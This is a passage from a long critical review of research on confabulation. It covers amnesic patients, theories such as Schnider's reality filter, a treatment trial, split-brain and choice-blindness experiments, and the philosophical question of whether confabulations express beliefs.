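| False answers about general knowledge | 1.3 | 0.5 | No |
| Answers about things that do not exist, out of 15 | 1.0 | 0.4 | No |
| False words when recalling a list | 4.1 | 3.3 | No |

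(The averages in the last row come from the patients' individual scores.)

The groups were bound to differ in orientation, since a patient had to be disoriented to count as one of the ten. This makes the next two rows harder to interpret. Scores on the picture task correlated so strongly with disorientation (−0.80) that the task may measure disorientation in general. Schnider would accept this, because he thinks disorientation and acting on confabulations both come from a failure of the filter. But someone who doubts this shared cause can't use these results to separate the two.

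A formula that combined the face task with delayed recall of the word list classified 93% of the patients correctly, including all ten who acted on their stories. That figure probably overstates the formula's accuracy, because the statistical procedure chose these two measures from about twenty, and Nahum and colleagues then tested the formula on the same patients it was derived from. Ten of the 29 patients had also taken part in the group's earlier study of the face task. The evidence would be more convincing if the formula worked on new patients at another hospital.

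The face task may also be less specific than the theory requires. Schnider reports that in the earlier study these patients learned the disk's location as well as other amnesic patients did, and had more difficulty only when it moved. In the 2012 study they were also significantly worse at staying with the correct face before the disk moved.

Intrusions were not associated with any other form of confabulation, and none of the other tests predicted how many false words a patient would add to the list. The man with the spy stories gave 21 false answers on Dalla Barba's questionnaire, more than anyone else, but added only one false word. Another man added 20 false words, although he knew where he was and did not act on any false story. However, he never took the questionnaire.

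Momentary confabulations were harder to identify. All 19 patients who took the questionnaire gave at least one false answer, whereas healthy people normally give none, so by that standard all of them confabulated. But the number of false answers did not reliably show who acted on false beliefs. One patient who did so gave a single false answer, while another gave seven and acted on none of them.

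The best predictor of false answers was a test in which people first join numbers in order and then alternate between numbers and letters. The more the switching slowed patients down, the more they confabulated, and the extra time it took accounted for 70% of the variation in their false answers. Nahum and colleagues infer that some momentary confabulations come from poor mental flexibility. The man with the spy stories may again have strongly influenced the result, because he took 405 seconds over the second part.

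He also failed both of Schnider's tasks, with a picture score of 0.57, although he did not clearly act on his stories. Nahum and colleagues allow for such patients, and also mention rare ones who fail the tasks and behave inappropriately but do not confabulate because they hardly speak. This is plausible, but it makes the theory hard to refute, because a broken filter can now lead to false stories, inappropriate actions, both or neither.

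### Questions that nobody can answer

Dalla Barba's Confabulation Battery and its shorter versions contain questions about patients' own past, their present situation and general facts. They also include questions to which the right answer is "I don't know". In the Spanish version, these include what the patient did on a certain day in 1985, what the made-up word "adikapo" means, and who won the World Cup in 1977, when there was none.

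Like the Premola questions, these questions test whether patients confabulate to fill gaps in their memory. The retired office worker could say he was at the office on March 13, 1985 as easily as he says he was there yesterday. But Nahum and colleagues' patients gave so few false answers to such questions that the researchers did not analyse them separately, although the same patients gave many false answers about their own lives.

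This seems to count against the idea that confabulation fills gaps in memory. *Confabulations (II)*, a review of the proposed explanations, calls the early gap-filling models outdated, but Nahum and colleagues found some support for them. They asked patients 15 questions about things that do not exist, such as "What is a watercove?" Patients who answered more of these questions also tended to give more false answers on Dalla Barba's questionnaire, with a correlation of 0.69.

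That correlation depends heavily on one person. Only 15 patients took both sets of questions, and 11 of them never answered a question about a non-existent thing. The man with the spy stories answered five, the most of anyone. Recalculating the correlation from the individual scores that Nahum and colleagues published gives their figure of 0.69, but leaving him out lowers it to about 0.30, which could easily be chance in a group of 14. So the study offers very little support for gap-filling, except perhaps in his case.

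A better defence of the hypothesis is that patients might fill only the gaps they find shameful. Bonhoeffer thought that patients covered up gaps out of embarrassment, and people are not embarrassed at forgetting what they did on a particular day decades ago, as they would be at not knowing whether they are married. Patients' answers to the unanswerable questions are therefore good evidence against a general urge to fill gaps, but they don't rule out this narrower one. To test it, researchers would have to compare gaps that are equally large but differ in how embarrassing they are.

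Until someone does, the evidence is mostly against the ICD-11's description of confabulation as the filling of memory gaps.

### Searching memory and checking the result

Moscovitch and Gilboa explain confabulation as a failure of strategic retrieval, in which a faulty memory comes to mind and the patient fails to check it properly. As Triviño and colleagues describe the theory, the check can fail at either of two stages. The first is early and unconscious, and gives a memory its feeling of rightness. In the second, people deliberately search their memory and verify what they find.

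The early stage resembles Schnider's filter, but the two theories differ about what goes wrong. Schnider's filter only marks whether a memory concerns the present, whereas strategic retrieval should matter for any memory that takes some effort to recall, including memories unrelated to the patient's own life.

In 2006 Gilboa and others asked patients to retell fairy tales and Bible stories. Nahum and colleagues report that confabulating patients, whom Gilboa had identified by their inappropriate actions, got more details wrong than other patients. Schnider's view that confabulating patients confuse the past with the present does not easily explain errors such as giving Noah the wrong number of sons. Gilboa and others also found that the picture task did not reliably pick out confabulating patients. Nahum and colleagues suggest this was because it did not take account of how severe each patient's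 amnesia was.

Other evidence favours Schnider. In the 2012 study, patients who acted on their stories did not give significantly more false answers about general knowledge than other amnesic patients. *Distorted Temporal Consciousness and Preserved Knowing Consciousness in Confabulation* (La Corte, George and colleagues, 2011) describes TA, who had a burst aneurysm. He confabulated about his past, his whereabouts and his future, but not about impersonal facts. The two sets of results may be compatible. Retelling a fairy tale takes much more searching of memory than saying what "bed" means, so a patient could answer a short factual question correctly and still make mistakes in a long story.

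Dalla Barba, one of the researchers who studied TA, and La Corte offer a third explanation in *A neurophenomenological model for the role of the hippocampus in temporal consciousness* (2015). They argue that patients mostly mistake a habit for a particular event. A man who went to the office every day for thirty years remembers this routine as something he did yesterday. Such stories are ordinary enough to pass unnoticed. A patient called MG, who was waiting for a brain scan, told the radiologist that he had brought a friend to the neurology department that day, and that the neurologist had noticed MG had problems too and sent him for a scan. The radiologist suspected nothing, although there was no friend.

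In the studies that Dalla Barba and La Corte cite, fewer than 5% of confabulations were bizarre or implausible. Triviño and colleagues found fantastic confabulations in 12 of their 20 patients, but six of those 12 produced them only occasionally. These figures are compatible because a patient can produce one fantastic confabulation among many ordinary ones.

Habits can explain the confabulations of the office worker and the psychiatrist just as well as Schnider's filter can. They explain less well why a woman said her examiner had shown her a camel made of dots, since she had moved a single event to the wrong day. Her case does not refute Dalla Barba and La Corte, who claim only that habits explain the most common type of confabulation.

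Dalla Barba and La Corte also disagree with Schnider about damage to the hippocampus. They hold that every confabulating patient has at least part of one hippocampus intact, and cite a review of 79 cases in which nobody had hippocampal damage. Schnider replies that hippocampal damage may be extreme in patients who confabulate. Of the ten patients in the 2012 study who acted on their stories, one had damage on both sides of the brain in the inner temporal lobe, where the hippocampus lies. Dalla Barba and La Corte could answer that the damage was not complete.

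Schnider places the critical damage in the orbitofrontal cortex or structures directly connected with it. Dalla Barba and La Corte count more than twenty areas where damage has led to some form of confabulation. Triviño and colleagues' patients all acted on false memories, and one man had a bleed towards the back of the right hemisphere, far from the orbitofrontal cortex. He is a counterexample to Schnider's claim unless the bleed affected a connection to that cortex.

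*Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex*, a review of studies of brain-damaged patients, comes closer to Schnider's view. It links confabulation to the lower middle part of the frontal lobes, especially the rear of that area. The review also suggests that Phineas Gage, who survived an iron bar through the front of his head in 1848, may have confabulated. He told his young nephews and nieces extraordinary stories about his adventures, which his mother said had no basis in fact. This is weak evidence, because many people without brain damage also invent stories to entertain children.

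### Whether patients remember what they would like to be true

Aikaterini Fotopoulou and colleagues have proposed that patients' motives influence what they confabulate. For example, someone who has lost his health and his job might remember a more pleasant life than the one he has. Liverani and colleagues explain that this proposal is based on the finding that confabulations have a positive emotional bias, and that another team found a similar bias in what confabulating patients falsely recalled and recognised. According to *Confabulations (II)*, motivational explanations have begun to regain popularity.

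Some confabulations are much more unpleasant than the truth. The man who thought he had to arrange his wife and daughter's funeral had a living family who visited him. Korsakoff had already described gloomy confabulations. But a bias toward pleasant confabulations is only a tendency, so a few sad ones don't disprove it. Pleasant confabulations may also have another explanation. Most patients are in hospital, so almost any memory of ordinary life will be more cheerful than their real situation, whether or not they wish it were true.

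Liverani and colleagues tested whether pleasant material affects the reality filter. They showed 19 healthy volunteers photographs, half of them emotionally neutral and half positive. The volunteers were slightly less accurate with the positive ones in both runs. But the brain response that Schnider associates with filtering was equally strong for both kinds, and the researchers concluded that positive emotion does not influence the filter.

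This experiment is weak evidence about patients. The volunteers had working filters and made hardly any mistakes, and a pleasant picture of a landscape is not something they wished were true of their own lives. The experiment suggests that a healthy filter does not let a memory through just because it is pleasant. Once the filter has failed, many outdated memories may come to mind, and a patient's wishes could still influence which of them he talks about, so Schnider and Fotopoulou could both be right.

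### Training patients to check their memories

Triviño and colleagues ran what they believe was the first controlled trial of a treatment for confabulation. Their 20 patients in Granada had been confabulating for at least three months without improvement. Ten started treatment immediately, and ten went on a waiting list for three weeks.

The treatment took nine sessions over three weeks. In each, the patient had to learn twelve items, such as words, pictures, news stories or photographs from his own life. He recalled them straight away and again after ten minutes. He also had to say whether he had seen, heard or imagined each item, and whether it came from him or from the therapist.

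The therapist then corrected every error in his answers, showing him the original item again so that he could not dispute the correction. She told him to pay closer attention and think before answering, and said that giving no answer was better than guessing.

In test sessions without corrections, the treated patients' confabulations fell from an average of 30.0 to 8.1, while those of the patients on the waiting list rose from 29.9 to 35.5. Five of the waiting patients later had the treatment and ended with an average of 11.0. Families reported fewer arguments at home. All ten treated patients had been acting on false memories before the treatment, and only one still did so afterwards, at most once a week. The ten on the waiting list still did so every day.

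After treatment, the treated patients left about as many items unanswered as before, but their correct answers almost doubled, from 22.0 to 42.6. This is further evidence against gap-filling. If patients had been inventing answers because they had nothing to report, one would expect training against guessing to replace the inventions with silence. They must have been able to find the right answer at least some of the time. They remained amnesic, however, and on a separate word-list test the 15 treated patients recalled about two of sixteen words after a delay, both before and after treatment.

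Triviño and colleagues conclude that the patients' ability to check their memories was probably intact but unused, since restoring an ability destroyed by the injury would have taken longer than three weeks. After the training, patients were also less certain of the few confabulations that remained. Hirstein claims that a confabulating patient should know that his thought is ill-grounded. Bortolotti and Cox objected that he may be unable to know it, but at least some patients can apparently learn to catch such errors. The result is harder to reconcile with a filter that works before the patient is aware of anything, unless a later check can compensate for its failure.

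The trial has weaknesses. A neuropsychologist assigned the early patients to groups in sequence rather than at random, and assigned later ones by where they lived, putting people from the city on the waiting list. The therapist knew who had received the treatment. Patients on the waiting list also had far less contact with her, so part of the benefit may have come from attention and encouragement rather than from the corrections. A fairer comparison would give the control group nine sessions of a different exercise.

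It is also unclear how long the improvement lasts. Triviño and colleagues write that it persisted beyond 18 months, but they followed up only five patients and did not analyse the results statistically. Three patients averaged 14.7 confabulations after 3 months, one had none after 9 months, and one had 6 after 18 months. These numbers are encouraging, but the claim about 18 months rests on one person and needs testing in a larger study.

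### Schizophrenia

Everyone in these group studies had a brain injury or a neurological disease, and Triviño and colleagues excluded anyone with a history of psychiatric illness. But Schnider thinks reality filtering may also fail in schizophrenia. He cites a study by Badcock and others in which patients with schizophrenia who were actively hallucinating failed his picture task.

Schnider connects this with dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain that many researchers suspect is overactive in schizophrenia. His group gave healthy people a very difficult version of the picture task. Participants wrongly answered yes more often after taking L-DOPA, which the brain turns into dopamine, than after taking risperidone, which blocks it. As Schnider describes it, the comparison does not show whether L-DOPA made people worse or risperidone made them better, but either would mean that dopamine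 affects performance on the task.

Failing the same test does not prove that people have the same disorder, though if the same filter fails in both groups, that would be a good reason to use one word for both. Badcock's patients were hallucinating, which is not the same as confabulating. In amnesic patients, poor scores go with severe disorientation and with acting on old habits. But a man with schizophrenia who believes that the secret service is following him may know where he is and what year it is. If he also fails the picture task, a faulty filter is not enough to produce the syndrome that Schnider's theory was meant to explain. Nahum and colleagues write only that reality filtering may be deficient in active psychosis.

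The story-recall study by Nathaniel-James and Frith (1996) has a different problem, because they counted anything a patient with schizophrenia added to a story as a confabulation. These errors look like intrusions. In Nahum and colleagues' patients, intrusions were not connected with any other form of confabulation, and the man who added twenty false words to a list was well oriented. If additions to a story work in the same way, they tell us very little about whether people with schizophrenia confabulate as the dentist did.

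They may not work in the same way, though. Gilboa's patients, who acted on their confabulations, got fairy tales wrong. Unlike recalling a list of words, retelling a story requires putting events in order and leaving out what doesn't belong. Researchers could settle this by giving both groups the same stories and picture task, and recording how well oriented each patient was and whether he acted on what he said.

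What patients say does not reliably distinguish the two groups. Nahum and colleagues classed as a confabulation the belief of the man who thought soldiers had come to kill him because he was a spy, but a psychiatrist might easily hear the same story from someone with schizophrenia and call it a delusion. They also knew that his brain had been starved of oxygen, that he could recall nothing from a word list after a delay, and that he did badly on almost every test they gave him. Kopelman would point to these facts because his definition depends on the cause of the false memory.

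A patient with schizophrenia and a good memory could tell the same story, and his doctors would have good reason to treat him differently. The therapist in Triviño and colleagues' study could correct a wrong answer by showing the patient the photograph he had misremembered, but no photograph would prove to someone that he is not a spy. A broad definition of confabulation can cover both men, but it would also have to cover the man who added twenty words to a list, who seems to have had very little in common with either of them.

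## Experiments in which the researcher knows the real cause of a choice

When a patient explains his own behaviour, his doctors seldom know for certain what caused it. Psychologists have avoided this problem by arranging the cause themselves, usually in secret, and then asking the person why he acted as he did. If he gives a confident answer that leaves out the arranged cause, they have good reason to think he made the answer up.

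### The chicken and the shovel

Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux used this design in the 1970s with split-brain patients, including a teenage boy known as P.S. They had him look at a point in the middle of a screen and briefly flashed a picture on each side of it. Anything to the left of that point reaches only the right half of the brain, and anything to the right reaches only the left half, which controls speech. They showed a chicken's claw on the right and a snowy scene on the left.

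P.S. then had to choose, from a set of cards in full view, the ones that went with what he had seen. His right hand, which the left half of the brain controls, pointed to a chicken. His left hand pointed to a shovel, which matched the snow. When Gazzaniga and LeDoux asked him why, he said that the claw went with the chicken and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed.

The speaking half of P.S.'s brain had no information about the snow. But he could see his hand pointing at a shovel, and he could talk about the claw, so the chicken shed was a reasonable inference. He was mistaken to offer it as the reason he had pointed, because he could only have been guessing. In a similar test, the experimenters flashed the word "walk" to a patient's right hemisphere. He got up, and when they asked where he was going, he said he wanted a Coke.

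Gazzaniga concluded that the left hemisphere contains an "interpreter", a system that makes up explanations for whatever the person does, and that healthy people have it too. Studies of split-brain patients can't establish the claim about healthy people, because healthy people's hemispheres are connected.

Hypnosis comes closer to testing it. In her post *Confabulatory explanations*, Bortolotti describes volunteers who saw a stranger in the mirror because a hypnotist had suggested it, and who had forgotten the suggestion as instructed. When challenged, they said the stranger was older than they were or had eyes of a different colour. But the researchers chose volunteers who were highly hypnotisable, so most people might not respond this way.

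### Four identical pairs of stockings

In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson tried to show that ordinary people explain ordinary choices wrongly. In a study they presented as a consumer survey, they asked 52 passers-by which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality, and why. In a fuller report the next year, they wrote that 12% chose the leftmost pair, 17% the second, 31% the third and 40% the rightmost.

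Nobody mentioned position as a reason. When the interviewer asked whether it could have made a difference, nearly everyone said no, often with "a worried glance". Another 378 people compared four different nightgowns and also favoured the right-hand side. Nisbett and Wilson had not planned to study position. They had tried to influence people's choices by changing how the garments smelled, which did not work.

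The stocking study is weaker evidence about any one shopper than most retellings suggest. If position had made no difference, about 13 of the 52 people would have picked the rightmost pair, and about 21 did. Many of those who denied that position had influenced them may therefore have been right. They were still wrong if they said their pair was better made, but they had been asked which pair was the best quality, which implies that one was better than the others.

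Position may not have been the immediate cause either. Nisbett and Wilson suggest that people were "shopping around", holding off from the first pairs they saw in favour of later ones. Bortolotti (2017) notes in *Stranger than Fiction* that Ben Newell and David Shanks also dispute that position determined the choices. She replies that the answers would be evidence of confabulation even if they were right about the cause. That seems fair, since no pair was softer than the others on either account.

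In another study, Nisbett and Wilson had 81 students memorise word pairs, such as "ocean" and "moon", and later asked them to name a detergent. On average, such pairs doubled the frequency of the answer they were meant to prompt (here, the brand Tide), from 10% to 20%. The students remembered the pairs but almost never gave them as a reason, saying instead that their mother used Tide or that they liked the box. When asked directly, about a third said the words had probably influenced them. But for some words, far more students said this than the words could have influenced, so even those who named the right cause may have been guessing.

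In another study, 152 students read a scene from a novel in which a baby drowns, some of them without a passage about the baby's messy crib. Leaving the passage out made no detectable difference to the scene's emotional impact, yet 86% of those who had read the passage said it had increased the impact. Students who had not read it predicted much the same effect. Nisbett and Wilson infer that people explain their reactions by what seems plausible, using ideas shared by their culture, rather than by observing their own minds.

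Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge that the cause they arranged may have been only one of several, so a student who says he thought of Tide because his mother uses it may be naming a more important one. They also don't rule out that people could explain their choices accurately, for instance if they were trained or were interrupted while deciding.

### Reasons for choices never made

Research of this kind soon stalled. According to Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006), in *How something can be said about telling more than we can know*, researchers usually compared people's explanations with outsiders' predictions, but too many things influence both. Researchers lacked an explanation that had to be wrong, which they could compare with ordinary ones.

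The same group had already used a card trick to produce such explanations, described in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005). An experimenter held up photographs of two women, and the participant pointed to the one he found more attractive. The experimenter then slid the photograph across the table and asked the participant why he had chosen it. On some trials, the experimenter used a second card hidden behind the first to hand over the photograph the participant had turned down.

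Each of 120 people judged 15 pairs, three of which involved a switch. They noticed only 46 of 354 switches (13%) at the time. Including people who said afterwards that they had noticed something raised the figure to at most 26%. People who could take as long as they liked noticed switches more often than those who had two or five seconds, but how alike the two women looked made no difference. Johansson and Hall call this failure to notice a switch "choice blindness".

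Some participants gave reasons that could not have explained their original choice. One had pointed to a blonde woman, received the photograph of a dark-haired one and said he had chosen her for her dark hair. Others gave reasons that fitted only the woman they had really chosen, such as her smile, when the woman in the photograph they received looked solemn. Most reasons, such as a nice nose, would have suited either face.

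Independent raters who didn't know which trials involved a switch found the reasons for switched photographs just as detailed, emotional and confident as the reasons for photographs people had really chosen. In the 2006 study, Johansson and colleagues repeated the experiment with 80 people, who detected 27.5% of the switches. The researchers used word counts and a computer analysis of meaning to compare 163 explanations of switched choices with 228 of real ones, and again found very few differences.

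Johansson and colleagues mention a radical interpretation of this similarity, that most everyday explanations of choices are also confabulated. A less radical one is that people in both situations looked at the photograph in their hand and described what was attractive about it. This might be a poor way to recall a reason, but it would often produce a true answer when the photograph was the one they had chosen.

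Choice blindness also occurs with taste and smell. *Choice Blindness* (2006), a dissertation from Lund University, reports that supermarket shoppers who tasted two jams or smelled two teas noticed no more than a third of the switches. Vogel, Hall and colleagues (2024), in *The right face at the wrong place*, found that people can also make the opposite error, confidently rejecting the face they wanted when they had reached it by the wrong movement. So people may track where they pointed more closely than what they got.

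### Political answers that stayed changed

The reasons someone gives for a choice he never made may influence what he thinks later. Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018), in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, tested this with two groups from Lund, of 140 and 232 people. The participants marked on a tablet how far they agreed with 12 proposals, such as returning Swedish schools to state control. The experimenter then went over four of the answers with them. The tablet had secretly moved two of these to the other side of the scale, so that agreement became disagreement or the reverse.

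Half the participants only had to read out each answer and confirm it, while the other half also had to explain it. Anyone could press a button to change an answer that looked wrong, and people corrected about half of the switched ones. Everyone rated the same proposals again on paper a few minutes later and after about a week. Where people had accepted the switched answer, their ratings moved towards it by roughly these amounts on a 100-point scale, combining both experiments:

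| What participants did with the switched answer | Shift after a few minutes | Shift after about a week |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed it | 20 points | 10 points |
| Confirmed it and gave reasons | 30 points | 20 points |

After a week, 41% of these ratings in the first experiment and 47% in the second were still on the opposite side of the scale from the original answer. For proposals where the tablet had not changed the answer, the figures were 12% and 17%.

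The table overstates the trick's effect on an average person, because those who accepted a switch tended to have weaker and less confident opinions to begin with. Comparing all switched answers with all unswitched ones avoids this problem. By that comparison, a single false mark on a tablet made a difference of 12 to 13 points after a few minutes and 5 to 7 after a week.

The effect of giving reasons is less certain. People who had to explain their answers corrected the switches more often, about 55% of the time compared with 45%, so those who still accepted a switch after trying to defend it may have cared less about the issue. When Strandberg and colleagues included the corrected answers, giving reasons made no significant difference in either experiment. People's initial confidence did not predict how far their ratings moved, which supports the researchers' interpretation. But the time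 people spent explaining a switched answer they had accepted did not predict it either, which is surprising if explaining changes the attitude.

*Does Confabulation Pose a Threat to First-Person Authority?* (de Bruin and Strijbos, 2019) offers one way to approach the separate question of what such a lasting change implies about belief. It argues that people's authority to say what they themselves think depends on being able to keep their words and actions in line with each other. Although the tablet supplied the opinion, a student who defends a switched answer and gives a similar one a week later does fairly well by that standard.

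### Forced confabulation

Quin Chrobak and Maria Zaragoza controlled the cause of a memory rather than of a choice. In a 2008 study, they showed people a film clip and then made them describe events that had not happened in it. The participants objected strongly, but the interviewer insisted until they invented something. A week later, few of them mistook their inventions for things they had seen. But after eight weeks, when they described the film in their own words, they included the invented events nearly half the time. In later experiments, Chrobak and Zaragoza found that an invention was more likely to become a false memory if it explained something the film had left unexplained.

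Psychologists call this "forced confabulation", but the name fits only the second stage, two months later, when the participants may well have believed what they had made up. During the interview they knew they were making things up, so they did not meet Hirstein's condition that confabulators believe their claims.

The study also gives reason for caution about interviews with patients, such as the one in which HW came up with a first wife under questioning. A patient might come to remember an answer that he first gave only because someone pressed him. But he would have to retain the answer, which someone with severe amnesia may be unable to do.

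### Whether people are only being polite

Someone who notices that he has the wrong photograph might play along to avoid embarrassing the experimenter. Nisbett and Wilson admit that people may have denied the influence of position because they were afraid of looking silly. Johansson told the British Psychological Society that interviews after his experiment had ruled out such explanations. But someone who kept quiet about a mistake out of politeness during the experiment might also do so in the interview.

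Better evidence comes from the political experiments, in which about 40% of participants corrected one switched answer but not the other. Politeness doesn't explain this well, because someone willing to correct one answer could have corrected the other. It also doesn't explain why a participant would praise a woman's dark hair when a vague compliment would have been enough.

Strandberg and colleagues address a related worry, that people change their later answers to please the researcher. They point out that participants in older persuasion experiments knew the view they were defending was not their own, whereas here they thought it was. This reply holds for anyone the trick deceived, but a participant who noticed the switch and kept quiet could still have tried to look consistent a week later, and the researchers can't say how many did.

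### Reasons that are true of the object

A stronger objection is that these people may be answering a different question. "Why did you choose this one?" can be a request for the cause of the choice or for a justification. Bortolotti imagines three shoppers who all take the rightmost stockings and say they chose them because they were the brightest. The first chose them because their position made them look brighter, so her explanation is correct even though the stockings are not brighter. The second chose them because of their position and is wrong about the cause. The third also chose them because of their position, but is only trying to say what would make stockings worth choosing.

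Only the second shopper confabulates in Bortolotti's sense. Bortolotti assumes that most people in the study were like this shopper. She thinks the third shopper is also mistaken, because brightness cannot justify choosing one of four identical pairs. This argument does not work when the objects differ. In Bortolotti's own example, a woman picks a nightgown because of its position but says she chose it for its softness. The nightgown really is the softest, so the woman is wrong only about why she chose it.

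Most explanations in the choice blindness experiments can be read as accurate descriptions of the woman in the photograph, who does have big eyes or a kind face. If participants were only saying what they liked about the photograph, they made no claim about the cause of their choice and did not confabulate. That is much harder to argue for the participants who said they had *chosen* a woman for a feature that only the woman they rejected had.

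*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) similarly criticizes the stocking study, arguing that the researchers asked people for the psychological causes of their decision, when introspection can at best reveal the process of deciding. If so, the study is poor evidence that people cannot observe their own thinking, though it still shows that they will give a cause they cannot observe.

### How well the findings hold up

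Choice blindness is among the more secure findings from these experiments. Strandberg and colleagues list studies that found it in financial decisions, eyewitness testimony and judgements made by touch. Its lasting effects are less well established. Another team found that switching faces changed people's preferences at first but not a week later. Strandberg and colleagues replicated the political result, but both experiments took place at the same university, and neither followed people beyond about a week.

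The stocking study had 52 participants and found an effect that nobody had predicted. A pattern that uneven would arise by chance a little more than once in a hundred times, so the evidence is respectable but not overwhelming. Murray and Finocchiaro warn philosophers who write about confabulation against relying on questionable experiments, yet they use the stocking study as one of their main examples.

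### Confabulation or rationalization

Some authors accept these findings but would not call them confabulation. The philosopher John Doris prefers "rationalizations", to distinguish them from what doctors see in patients. Rationalizing usually means finding a respectable reason for an action that had another cause. The word suits the shoppers, who are not reporting a false memory of an event and presumably have healthy brains.

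Murray and Finocchiaro agree that giving a faulty reason differs from reporting a false memory, but they deny that "confabulation" applies only to patients. They point out that patients give faulty reasons too, as when a blind person blames the lighting. HW's story about adopting his children is another example. If such answers are rationalizations, Doris's term "rationalization" applies to many patients, so it cannot separate them from healthy people. It distinguishes faulty reasons from false memories, and patients and healthy people produce both.

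Keeling (2018), in *Confabulation and rational obligations for self-knowledge*, argues that people feel obliged to know the reasons for their own attitudes and confabulate because they want to have met this obligation. That would explain why their faulty reasons sound respectable, as when shoppers cite quality and never say that they just grabbed the nearest pair. It would not explain why a split-brain patient says that the key in his hand is a pen, because nobody has asked him for a reason.

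These experiments support the broad definition in one respect. Participants with no memory disorder make sincere and confident claims on poor grounds, and a definition limited to amnesia excludes such cases. But some of their false claims are well grounded. A participant who says "I chose her" about a switched photograph has excellent grounds, since he pointed at a photograph and the experimenter appeared to hand him the same one. Only his claim that he chose her for her dark hair is confabulated.

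The experiments give much less support to the idea that healthy people and amnesic patients confabulate for the same reason. In nearly all of them, the researcher hid the relevant information or the participant had no access to it, and the participant's answer was often a sensible conclusion from the information that remained. By contrast, no one was hiding information from the dentist who kept leaving the hospital to see his patients.

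## Whether a confabulated statement expresses a belief and counts as an assertion

If a man who confabulates keeps walking out of hospital to see his patients, it is fairly easy to tell what he believes. Most people who confabulate just answer a question, and the listener has to judge whether they believe the answer from what they say and whatever else the listener knows about them.

### Six marks of belief

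Philosophers disagree about what belief is, but they look for much the same signs of it. Six come up repeatedly in the debate about delusions and confabulation:

- Sincere avowal: the person says it is so and is not trying to mislead anyone.
- Guiding action: he behaves as though it were so when something he wants depends on it.
- Confidence: he feels sure, or at least surer of it than of the alternatives.
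- Fit with other beliefs: he draws the obvious conclusions from it and does not also accept things that contradict it.
- Response to evidence: he had some evidence for it in the first place, and good evidence against it would make him hesitate.
- Stability: he would say the same tomorrow unless something had changed his mind.

Several of these can be missing in someone who seems sincere. Bortolotti, in *Psychiatric Classification and Diagnosis*, collects examples from patients with delusions. One woman said in a single conversation that her husband had died four years earlier and that he was a patient on her ward. Another was sure that a man was sending her messages of love through car licence plates. A man who said that the hospital staff wanted to poison him ate the food they gave him.

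Confabulating speakers do unevenly on the six marks too:

| Mark | The dentist, who acts on his story | HW, who only answers questions | FD, who denies her paralysis | A healthy person explaining a switched photograph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sincere avowal | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless he is being polite |
| Guiding action | Yes | Not tested | Mixed: she sets about clapping, but with one hand | Not tested |
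| Confidence | High | Mixed: he laughs at his own story | High | About as high as for a real choice |
| Fit with other beliefs | Doubtful, since he is himself a patient | Poor, until he adds the adoptions | Poor, since she needs a wheelchair | Good |
| Response to evidence | Apparently poor | Poor: he rejects the record of his marriage | Poor: she says she can see the hand pointing | Not tested |
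| Stability | Lasts through repeated attempts to leave | The four months last, but the details change | Unknown for her, though other patients fluctuate | Not tested, though switched political answers partly lasted a week |

All four avow what they say, but nobody would have called them confabulators otherwise, so the top row adds no new information. Only the dentist scores well on action, partly because nobody arranged a test for HW or the healthy participant. HW's doctors could have asked him to choose an anniversary card or to fill in a form with the date of his wedding. Until someone tries this with a patient like him, we can't infer anything about what he believes from the missing score.

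### Taking people at their word

Hirstein makes belief a condition of confabulation because confabulators are sincere, and Bortolotti likewise writes that they regard the story as true. Turnbull and colleagues, in a 2004 definition that Bortolotti quotes, go further and define confabulations as a kind of false belief, a plainly wrong opinion that the patient keeps despite clear evidence against it.

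Patients' apparent sincerity does not establish that they believe their confabulations, because the evidence mostly shows that they are not trying to mislead anyone. Calling them sincere in a stronger sense already assumes that they believe what they say, so it can't be used to prove that they do.

Turnbull and colleagues' definition has a different fault, since it counts only patients who resist correction. But HW changed his account of the adoptions as soon as the interviewer questioned it, and the treated patients in Granada learned to correct many of their errors. If a man gives up a false memory when he sees the photograph he had misremembered, he presumably believed the memory until then.

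Ordinary usage gives this position some support. Rose, Machery and colleagues (2017), in *Behavioral Circumscription and the Folk Psychology of Belief*, analysed the answers of 5,554 people in 22 countries to a story about a man called Don. After a brain injury, Don tells everyone that an impostor has replaced his wife, Katherine. In one version he refuses to eat, go to the cinema or share a bed with her. In the other he still does all these things with her. Of those who read the first version, 91% said Don believes that Katherine is an impostor, as did 80% of those who read the second.

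A clear majority ascribed the belief in 24 of the 26 samples. The exceptions were Iran, where people were divided about the second version, and Guangzhou, China, where only a slight majority ascribed the belief. Rose and colleagues conclude that once someone has sincerely asserted something, people largely disregard his actions in judging what he believes.

That conclusion is a little too strong for the results. Don's behaviour lowered the figure by 11 percentage points, and by 34 in Guangzhou. Participants could only say that he believed it or that he did not, so anyone who thought he half believed it had to pick one of those answers. Don could also eat and live with a woman he thought was an impostor if he enjoyed her company. A stricter test would have added to the story that Don never asks where the real Katherine has gone.

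Even a perfect survey would show only how people use the word "believe". That helps in reading doctors' notes, since doctors presumably use the word the same way, but it matters less to a philosopher who thinks ordinary usage is mistaken.

### Acting as if it were true

The philosopher Ruth Barcan Marcus thought that sincere words are often a poor guide to belief. Wilkinson (2013), in *The Status of Delusion in the Light of Marcus's Revisionary Proposals*, applies her account to delusions. On that account, believing something means being ready to act as if it were true, given one's other beliefs and one's wants and needs. In Marcus's example of belief without words, a man called Jean and his dog Fido, thirsty and stranded in a desert, both hurry towards a mirage. Fido believes that there is something to drink there, although he can't say so.

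Wilkinson treats what people do as better evidence of belief than what they say, because they risk more by acting than by speaking. For example, someone can call a bridge over a ravine safe without any risk to himself, but he may fall if he walks across it. So a boss who says he believes in the equality of the sexes but hires in a plainly sexist way does not believe in it. His sincere words show only that he *thinks* he does.

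On this account, a belief need not come from evidence. If a mad scientist could implant in someone a readiness to act as if the house were on fire, the victim would believe that it was, despite having no evidence. Wilkinson therefore thinks that a belief based on poor evidence, or held by someone who refuses to listen to better evidence, is a bad belief but still a belief. Gregory Currie, the best-known opponent of the view that delusions are beliefs, treats both faults as reasons to deny that they are. For Wilkinson, the only such reason is a conflict between what patients say and what they do.

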